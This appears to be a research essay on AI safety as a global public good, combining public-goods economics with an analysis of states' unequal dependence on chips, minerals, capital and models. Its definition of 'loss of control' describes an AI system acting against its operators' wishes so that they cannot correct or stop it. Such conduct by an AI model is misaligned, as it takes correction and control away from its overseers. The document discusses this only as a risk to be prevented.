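# AI Safety as a Global Public Good and Cooperation Between Unequally Dependent States

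## Public goods, free-riding and dependence between states

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Some of that harm can cross borders, so people in one country benefit when another country's systems are safe, no matter who paid to make them safe. Some researchers have therefore begun to describe AI safety as a *global public good*. In economics, this means a good that benefits people in all or most countries. One country can enjoy it without leaving less for the others, and no one can exclude anyone from it.

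The United States and China, the states with the most to contribute to AI safety, lead the development of AI and compete for military and economic advantage from it. They and many other states depend on one another for computer chips, minerals, investment and AI models, some far more than others. The economics of public goods explains why states may fail to produce something that would benefit them all. The study of interdependence, a branch of international relations, explains how one state's need for another's goods gives the supplier power.

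"Safety" here means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control whose harm crosses borders. In an accident, a system fails at a task its operators gave it in good faith. For example, an error in software that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout that spreads to neighbouring countries. Misuse means using a working system to cause harm, such as by writing malicious software or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from British, Chinese, American and other institutions, defines the safe development of advanced AI as protection against its negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders) while preserving its benefits. That definition also covers problems such as biased algorithms and lost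 privacy. A state can address much of this through its own laws, but it cannot make laws for a laboratory in another country.

### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are *rival*, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and *excludable*, meaning the supplier can keep people out. These properties combine to give four types of goods, shown here with international examples from Blomquist and colleagues.

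| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Textbooks usually credit the definition of a public good to the economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1954 paper expressed non-rivalry mathematically. The total amount *X* of a private good is the sum of what each person consumes. With a "collective consumption" good, each person consumes the whole amount, so *X* = *x*ᵢ for every person *i*, and one person's use "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* (Desmarais-Tremblay) traces the rest of the definition to Richard Musgrave, who first combined non-rivalry with non-excludability in 1969. The two-by-two table classifying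 goods by rivalry and excludability followed in 1973, in a textbook he wrote with Peggy Musgrave.

Non-rivalry and non-excludability cause different problems. Non-rivalry makes exclusion wasteful, because if one more country can use a finished safety technique without leaving less for the others, shutting that country out only reduces the total benefit. Non-excludability makes it hard to collect payment. A club good is non-rival but excludable, so its owners can charge an entry fee or admit only their allies. Sometimes a decision determines whether something is a club good or a public good. For example, a research result is a club good while a few allies keep it secret, and becomes a public good when one of them publishes it.

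Governments supply many goods that are not public goods in this sense. Musgrave's examples included school lunches, which are rival and excludable. He called them "merit goods" because the community considers them too important to leave to the market. Some may also value a non-rival good more than others do. A stable climate is equally available to a low-lying island and a mountainous inland state, but the island has more to lose without it.

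### Free-riding

Suppose a unit of safety costs 1 and brings a benefit worth 0.6 to each of two states, A and B, whichever of them buys it. Together they gain 1.2, which is more than the cost, so the unit is worth buying. But a state that pays alone spends 1 to get 0.6, so neither will buy it alone.

The same thing happens if each state can buy one unit. The table gives A's net gain first and then B's.

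| | B buys | B does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| **A does not buy** | 0.6, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

If B buys, A gets 0.6 by not buying and 0.2 by buying. If B does not buy, A gets 0 by not buying and loses 0.4 by buying. Not buying is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so neither buys and both get 0, although each would get 0.2 if both bought. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A state that benefits from the other's unit without buying one is *free-riding*.

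More generally, with *N* states that each gain *b* from a unit costing 1, the problem arises whenever *b* < 1 < *Nb*. The group as a whole then gains more than the unit costs, but no single state does. With two states, *b* has to lie between 0.5 and 1, but with 190 states it can lie anywhere between about 0.005 and 1, so a large group can leave many worthwhile things undone.

Desmarais-Tremblay found the first clear English statement of this reasoning in a footnote Musgrave published in 1939. Musgrave imagined a public service with many contributors. If one contributor pays less, the service hardly changes and nobody retaliates, so that contributor gains. But if all contributors reason this way, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and a year later the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to collective action in general.

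Musgrave's version of free-riding assumes a group so large that nobody notices a missing payment. Two large states, by contrast, have good reason to watch each other, and each can respond to a missed contribution by withholding its own if it detects the lapse. *Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping its commitment, therefore matters much more between two rivals than among Musgrave's taxpayers.

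Within a country, governments usually prevent free-riding through taxation. They make everyone contribute to national defence, for example, but there is no world government to do the same for the climate. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources written shortly after the 2007 Bali climate conference, illustrated the difficulty with the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Canada had joined but was exceeding its limits by more than 30 percent, and the treaty gave it no incentive to comply. Nor did the treaty give the United States, which had stayed out, any incentive to join.

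Companies face a version of the same problem. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, a firm pays the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so without intervention the market will probably supply too little safety. A government can correct this at home through regulation or subsidy, but it must then consider whether its own firms will bear costs that foreign competitors avoid.

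### When one state pays for all

If A gains 1.1 from each unit instead of 0.6, perhaps because it has more people and wealth to protect, it will buy a unit even if B contributes nothing, since its gain exceeds the cost of 1. B still gets its 0.6 for free. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) called a group a *privileged group* if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. He described the resulting distribution of costs as an exploitation of the great by the small.

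A privileged group gets some of the good, though not necessarily enough. Suppose a second unit still costs 1 and would be worth 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B. Together the two states would gain 1.3 from it, but A stops after the first unit because it counts only its own benefit. To get the second unit, B would have to pay part of the cost, so the two states would again have to bargain over how to split it.

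Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to great powers, which might contribute to AI safety while acting independently, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. They also warn of an effect that the arithmetic above omits. Uncoordinated moves can intensify competition between great powers, which may undo some of the safety those moves produced, so a state's willingness to contribute does not by itself determine whether the world ends up safer.

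### How contributions combine

So far each unit contributed has added to the total, but many public goods work differently. If A contributes 8 units and B contributes 2, the level of a *summation* good is 10, the total of all contributions. The level of a *weakest-link* good is 2, the smallest contribution, and the level of a *best-shot* good is 8, the largest.

Limiting climate change is a summation good, because warming depends on the world's total emissions and a tonne cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in another. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good. The disease killed over a million people a year when the campaign began, and as the Resources commentary recounts, the last naturally occurring case in an endemic country came in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around him, the virus could have spread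 again, whatever other countries had spent. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission protects everyone and a second, weaker mission adds nothing.

The type of public good affects how a state should use its next unit of effort. Suppose state A contributes 8 units and state B contributes 2. If the good is weakest-link, A gains nothing by going from 8 to 9 and should help B get from 2 to 3. Rich countries, for example, had a selfish reason to pay for smallpox eradication in poor ones, because the vaccine was costly and carried its own dangers, and they could stop using it once the disease was gone. If the good is best-shot, B's 2 units are wasted, and B might do better to support A's project.

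The way contributions combine also changes the temptation to free-ride. Suppose two states can each contribute 1 unit to a good that is worth 1.5 units to each of them. If it is a weakest-link good and both must contribute before either benefits, a state that expects the other to contribute does best by contributing too, since it nets 0.5 instead of nothing. It holds back only if it expects the other to hold back. This is an *assurance game*, where the obstacle is mistrust. If one contribution is enough for both, as with a best-shot good, the contributor nets 0.5 and the other state gets the full 1.5, so each would like to wait for the other. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this reasoning in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with subjects who contributed in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is lowest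 for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

That finding is compatible with the Resources commentary's confident prediction that some country would deflect the asteroid without any international agreement. Free-riding by almost everyone does no harm if one party does everything needed, and extinction is so bad that any state able to prevent it would. If the danger is less terrible, or if several capable states can each hope another will handle it, there is a real risk that they will wait.

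The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five classes in the book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced a table from the book. Three of the classes correspond to the types above under other names (aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort). Barrett adds *coordination*, where countries need only do the same thing, such as use the same standards for measuring time, and *mutual restraint*, where they need to refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Mutual restraint requires no shared fund, but Barrett rates it as difficult to enforce, while agreements on common standards are largely self-enforcing once enough countries have joined.

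Real cases often don't fit these classes exactly. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) finds that softer forms are common across borders. The smallest contribution matters most in a "weaker-link" good and the largest matters most in a "better-shot" good, but in both the other contributions still help. Its examples include dike building and atmospheric monitoring. Much of AI safety may be of this mixed kind, and different parts of it certainly belong to different types.

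### Trade and vulnerability

These calculations leave out the possibility that A can hurt B. States that trade with each other can hurt each other without force, by ending that trade.

*Asymmetric dependence* is a relationship in which one side would lose much more than the other if their exchange ended. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how states can exploit it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book that attracted almost no attention at the time but has recently drawn renewed interest, as the economist Barry Eichengreen describes. Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the power a dominant state gains by arranging its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Suppose B sells 40 percent of its exports to A, while A sells only 2 percent of its exports to B. Ending the trade would be a disaster for B but only a nuisance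 for A. Because B knows this, it takes A's wishes into account even if A never stops the trade.

The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest, according to *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Economic size is therefore a poor guide to which states can pressure others. Yang and Liu's measure covers threats to disrupt trade, but a state may have other kinds of economic power.

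Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea of dependence in *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, by separating *sensitivity* from *vulnerability*. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change abroad hurts a country before it has had time to adjust its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can. Suppose two countries buy all their natural gas from the same supplier, and the supplier doubles the price. Both suffer immediately and are equally sensitive. One has a port where tankers can unload, and within a few months it is buying elsewhere. The other has only the pipeline and keeps paying the higher price, so it is the vulnerable one and the only one over which the supplier has lasting power.

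A large import bill is weak evidence that a state depends on its supplier. To judge dependence, one has to know whether the buyer can find a substitute, at what price and how soon. The answer changes over time, because a buyer that fears a cut-off has a strong reason to develop alternatives, for example by building a port to import from other suppliers.

### Control of hubs

Keohane and Nye thought globalization would spread power more widely. They accepted that the United States looked like a hub in many networks, but expected other hubs to appear and the imbalances to shrink as new connections filled the gaps. Nye later argued that economic entanglement can restrain cyberattacks, because an attacker would also damage itself.

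The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They describe the world economy as a network of *nodes*, such as banks and internet exchanges, connected by *ties*. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A payment system that most banks use is more useful to the next bank than one with a handful of members, and the operators of central nodes also learn more from the traffic that passes through them. Over time a few hubs acquire most of the connections. Users then find it hard to leave, because a rival system is of little use unless many others switch at the same time. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but the hubs also give leverage to whichever state has legal authority over them.

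Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control over a network hub. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can watch everyone, lets the state collect information from what flows through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* lets it cut others off from the hub or punish them for using it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor's exploitation of its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

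"Weaponized Interdependence" opens with the United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and its decision to bring back sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. The sanctions had force largely because of the country's importance to the global financial network. European governments objected, and France's finance minister complained that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman".

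Hirschman, like Keohane and Nye, looked mainly at pairs of countries. In Farrell and Newman's account, state A can put pressure on state B even if they barely trade, as long as B's dealings with everyone else pass through a hub that A controls. This helps explain how the United States can have modest power by Yang and Liu's trade measure but a great deal of power in finance.

A state that possesses a hub also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both obtain information and cut off other countries, as long as they agreed among themselves. Over the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic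 institutions that would let it demand that other states be removed from the network.

The argument does not apply to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, because they have no hub to seize. Farrell and Newman also allow that even established networks may change in the longer run. Their detailed evidence comes from finance and the internet, and in 2019 they had only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. Others have since applied the idea to AI. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, for example, Ereli (2026) sees both effects in *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In a supply chain, a *chokepoint* is a stage with so few suppliers that they can deny others access.

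### Dependence and the incentive to pay

Dependence can change the free-riding problem. In the first example, each unit of safety costs 1 and brings 0.6 to each state. Now suppose A controls something that B needs, and threatens to inflict a loss of 0.5 on B unless B buys a unit. Buying costs B a net 0.4, which is less than the threatened loss, so B buys.

But nothing now makes A buy. A gains 0.6 from the unit it forced B to buy, while B ends up 0.4 worse off than if neither had bought one. If B could make an equal threat in return, both would buy and each would gain 0.2. One-sided power can therefore produce some safety while giving the weaker state good reason to resent the arrangement and look for another supplier. The threat stops working once B finds one, and it may fail sooner if B doubts that A would carry it out or suspects that A would keep the supply cut off whatever B did.

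The information that passes through a hub could also be used in a less coercive way. If A can see what B is doing, A can verify B's promises and may be more willing to make its own. But B might just as easily regard this access as spying.

Can rival states provide AI safety together, given that each would often prefer to rely on the other's efforts? Does their unequal dependence on one another for chips, minerals, capital and models make cooperation easier or harder?

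## Who depends on whom for chips, minerals, capital and models

Building and running an advanced AI model takes specialised chips, the minerals and machines needed to make them, electricity, money and skilled people. No country supplies all of these itself. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records which positions 47 countries and territories hold in it.

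Liu and Turobov distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government can usually regulate a company based at home, and it can inspect or close a foreign-owned factory inside its borders. They caution that neither link alone establishes government control.

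### The path of an AI chip

Nvidia, a US company, designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026). It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines from ASML, a Dutch firm. Packaging plants then mount each processor beside stacks of memory, most of which come from South Korea, and other companies build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

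Of these suppliers, Nvidia is the easiest for an American AI company to replace. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI rates their combined power as equal to that of 2 million H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute. A buyer that switches has to adapt its software, but it can start at once.

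A foreign government that switches from Nvidia to Google or Amazon still depends on an American company. The main alternative outside the United States is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's software is also less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

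ASML is much harder to replace. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, about 70 a year. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why nobody has copied them. A laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius to produce the light. Air and glass would absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make. The technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. ASML also stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and some of what they know comes only from experience.

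Japan's Nikon competes with ASML in an older kind of lithography. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but has not solved the problem of stamps wearing out. China has the strongest reason to build its own advanced machines because it cannot buy them, but Epoch AI doubts that it will have them before 2030. If ASML stopped all deliveries, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines but could not expand. Without ASML's engineers, those machines would probably become harder to keep running.

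ASML itself depends on the United States and China. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and it builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. In 2024, Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of its sales of immersion machines, the most advanced kind before EUV.

#### Fabrication in Taiwan

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data), and the United States had none in 2022, according to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, where one of its six planned factories was running by early 2026, reportedly with high yields. But the site will take time to supply a substantial share, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

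Even with the Arizona factories, the supply of advanced AI chips depends on Taiwan, where plants package almost all of them. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) estimates that replacing Taiwan's supply would take at least five years. Invezz is an investors' website and a weak authority for this estimate, but the pace in Arizona, where TSMC has been expanding its plans since 2020, makes it plausible.

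A halt in chip shipments from Taiwan would quickly affect the United States. In January 2026 the country got 94 percent of its imported graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, from Taiwan, according to the economics consultancy Chmura. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, estimated that a significant disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 percent. Existing data centres would keep working, but companies could not add capacity nearly as fast as they do now.

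China's economy would nonetheless suffer more than America's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others, that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China puts chips into a great many of the goods it makes. A forecast in Insurance Journal (2026) of the first year of a war over Taiwan has the same order:

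| Economy | Loss of GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| United States | 6.6% |

These losses include the effects of fighting and blocked trade, so they overstate what a loss of chips alone would do. They also measure whole economies rather than the AI industry alone. The American AI industry receives most of the world's advanced AI chips and would lose the most future compute, even if the rest of the American economy was damaged less than China's.

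Taiwan is itself vulnerable because it relies on imported energy. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts that reliance at 94 percent, compared with 85 percent for South Korea. The Middle East supplies 69 percent of Taiwan's imported crude oil and 38 percent of its imported liquefied gas. A conflict there, such as the 2026 war in Iran, can therefore threaten the factories on which American and Chinese companies both rely.

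#### Memory

An AI chip's usefulness depends on its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them very fast. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Supply is so tight that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory specification of its flagship chip for 2027.

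China's recent experience shows how a stockpile can postpone the harm from a cut-off. Before American export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Huawei's production will then depend on smuggling, slower types of memory, and what CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm can make. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is about two generations behind and has only begun to increase its output.

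Analysts disagree about how long this shortage will last. The technology research firm Futurum forecasts in *Escape Velocity* that China will be self-sufficient in ordinary memory by 2027 and in HBM4-class memory, the latest generation, by 2028. Epoch AI also expects Chinese output to grow rapidly, but even in its most optimistic calculation, Huawei's compute output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because China could learn to make good memory several years before it could make enough.

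#### What the sellers would lose

A cut-off also costs the seller. The three largest American makers of chip equipment earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), an ITIF report that argues for minimal export controls, models a complete break in US-China semiconductor trade. It estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion.

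If the model is right, China would replace American products mostly by buying from America's allies, so a break would hurt China much less if those allies kept selling. Within months, American companies would lose revenue and, with it, some of their research spending, while China would lose equipment and components, some of which it might need many years to replace.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank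 MUFG, estimates China's share of compute at 15 percent and the European Union's at less than 5 percent.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Liu and Turobov's distinction matters for the data centres these companies have abroad, where the host government has authority over the building and its power supply, while the United States has authority over the owner. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, US authorities can demand data from American companies even if the servers are in another country. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) counts this power as a form of leverage.

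China's own chip industry is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 compare Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about 15 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower memory that Chinese firms can supply, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

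This can be true even if Chinese chips are taking over their home market, as reports suggest. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic suppliers accounted for more than half of China's AI chip sales, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two firms to dominate sales for AI servers. But Nvidia has been retreating from China, and the legal market there is small compared with the American one, so a large share of this restricted market does not mean that supply meets demand.

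Smuggling is evidence that China still depends on foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, especially for training their most advanced models.

If China lost all remaining access to foreign chips and memory, the chips it already had would keep working, but it would fall behind fairly soon, because the amount of compute the world adds each quarter is doubling about every nine months. A year and a half into a cut-off, other countries would be adding compute four times as fast as when it began. China could narrow the gap with its own production, but most other countries in the same position could not.

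Those countries also could not easily turn to China for chips at present. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets and will start selling its next AI chip in 2027. But Chinese buyers are short of compute, and any chip Huawei exports reduces the supply available to them.

### Minerals

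China is usually the supplier of minerals. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard drives and precision machinery. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 percent. China made an even larger share of the magnets themselves.

Rare earth ore from a mine in Australia or the United States is of little use until a plant has separated the metals, which are chemically very similar, and most of the plants are in China. A country that opens a mine may still have to send its ore there. New refineries take years to build and have to compete with Chinese prices, so investors may want a government guarantee before they pay for one.

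A cut-off in magnet supplies can hurt manufacturers within weeks, because many keep only small stocks. In May 2025, a little over a month after China began restricting exports, Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the US commerce secretary linked the resumption of Nvidia's sales to China to the resumption of magnet shipments.

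Advanced chip manufacturing also uses gallium, germanium and antimony, as Deloitte notes, and China is the largest producer of all three. Chip factories need fairly small amounts of such materials, so a buyer with some warning can store enough for months or longer. China would lose some export income by withholding them, but far less than the value of the goods its customers make with them. The United States, Europe and Japan are therefore more vulnerable than China to a cutoff of these minerals, at least until they build their own refineries.

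A country that produces a raw material can still depend on others to process it. China is the largest producer of raw silicon, but Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon China uses in this supply chain. Chips require a purity that is hard to achieve, so China depends on foreign processing of silicon, as other countries depend on Chinese processing of rare earths.

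### Capital

Spending on data centres and other AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of the private money is American. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese total, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Shimabukuro 2026).

Private investment understates China's spending because the state does more of the investing there. King's College London describes a new national fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips, quantum computing and similar fields, and provinces and state-owned companies run other funds. But Chinese AI companies have less income to reinvest. Epoch AI found that the six leading ones earn about 10 percent as much from AI as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

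Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 share offering by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That is more than a quarter of all private investment in American AI in 2025. Few governments could put that much into one company, and those that cannot will find it hard to build a competitor to the leading American developers.

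Persian Gulf governments are among the few that can invest on this scale. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, has put money into OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. In return, the Gulf states want chips and models. The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. According to the British think tank Chatham House, the country gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI. Ereli describes a similar exchange in May 2025, when a group of regional deals combined Nvidia chips with investment commitments and security guarantees. Saudi Arabia announced its state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, at the same time.

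If this exchange ended, the Gulf states would probably lose more. The United States could raise much of the money from public markets or its largest technology companies, at a higher cost and with some delay, but the Gulf states could not buy comparable chips elsewhere. The withdrawal of Gulf investors would still hurt developers that had already committed to expensive data centres, perhaps within a few months if a funding round fell through. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment, but probably would not derail compute growth.

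### Access to models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most of the world pays for access to American ones. Customers send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer, so customers never hold a copy of the model. Chatham House describes EU member states as overwhelmingly dependent on large American companies for cloud computing and frontier models. Japan also relies on American providers for both.

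Dependence on foreign models leaves no time to prepare, since a developer can close an account the same day. The harm depends on who orders the withdrawal. If one company withdraws, its customers can move to another, perhaps within days for simple uses and more slowly where they have built the model into their own software. If the American government ordered every American company to withdraw, customers would have to find a model elsewhere. The companies would lose revenue, but a hospital or bank that had organised its work around a model would have the more urgent problem.

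A developer can also decline to sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and withheld it from general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

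Mythos Preview was in effect a club good, and Anthropic decided who could use it. Governments and companies without access could not buy the same help for their own defences. The exclusion was fairly short, because on June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish many of their best systems as *open-weight models*, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. No one can withdraw a downloaded copy, so if China stopped publishing models, users abroad would keep the ones they had, and the harm would appear over months as those models became outdated.

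How outdated a country's existing models became would depend on who else released new ones. Späth (2026) finds in *The Great AI Game* that open models have consistently come close to the frontier within months, and argues that this gives countries without frontier developers enough capability for most strategic purposes. The pattern may not last, and Späth expects it to depend on a contest between companies that want to protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them more cheaply.

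An open-weight model also needs chips to run on, and large models need a lot of them. A country that runs a downloaded Chinese model in an American company's data centre depends less on American models but still depends on American compute. According to Ereli, three American companies hold over 60 percent of the world cloud computing market. To escape both kinds of dependence, the country would need its own data centres, and in most cases it would fill them with American-designed chips made in Taiwan.

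Open models give China less power over their users than paid access could give the United States, because China cannot switch them off. China may still gain influence if foreign companies build their products around its models and come to want the next version. But it also depends on foreign buyers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China can create value from AI beyond the models themselves only if it can sell products such as sensors, devices and connected infrastructure abroad. Foreign governments could close their markets to these products, and Chinese firms would lose sales immediately. The buyers would then have to pay for replacements, and Rhodium Group doubts that the United States can match China's scale of production without a coalition of allies.

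## The case that rivals should provide AI safety together

*Joint provision* is the position that rival states should supply AI safety together. Many of its best-known supporters are scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior AI researchers from China and the West, held a three-day session in Venice in September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group urged states to recognise AI safety as a global public good and to cooperate on it even while they compete over AI capabilities.

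The argument for providing AI safety together applies the economics of public goods. Because harm from AI crosses borders and states can reuse one another's safety knowledge, a state that invests in safety receives only part of the benefit and so invests too little. If states coordinated, they could take into account how their spending benefits one another and invest more.

To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose two equal states each receive a benefit of 20√*G*, where *G* is their total spending on safety. One more unit of spending is then worth about 10/√*G* to each state, which falls as *G* rises. A state that counts only its own benefit stops adding to the total at *G* = 100, where another unit is worth no more than the 1 it costs. If the states count both benefits, they continue until 20/√*G* = 1, at *G* = 400. The table assumes they split the cost equally.

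| | Total spending | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Acting together | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

These numbers are invented, but the shortfall appears whenever states ignore the part of the benefit that goes abroad. States that act separately still provide some safety, but too little.

There is little evidence that AI is already causing large-scale harm across borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from a database of news reports, so growing press coverage probably explains some of the increase. The report also cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded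 in the year to June 2024. Only 322, under 3 percent, affected more than one member state, and many may have had nothing to do with AI. The case for joint provision therefore rests mainly on harms that have not happened yet, such as a loss of control over a much more capable system.

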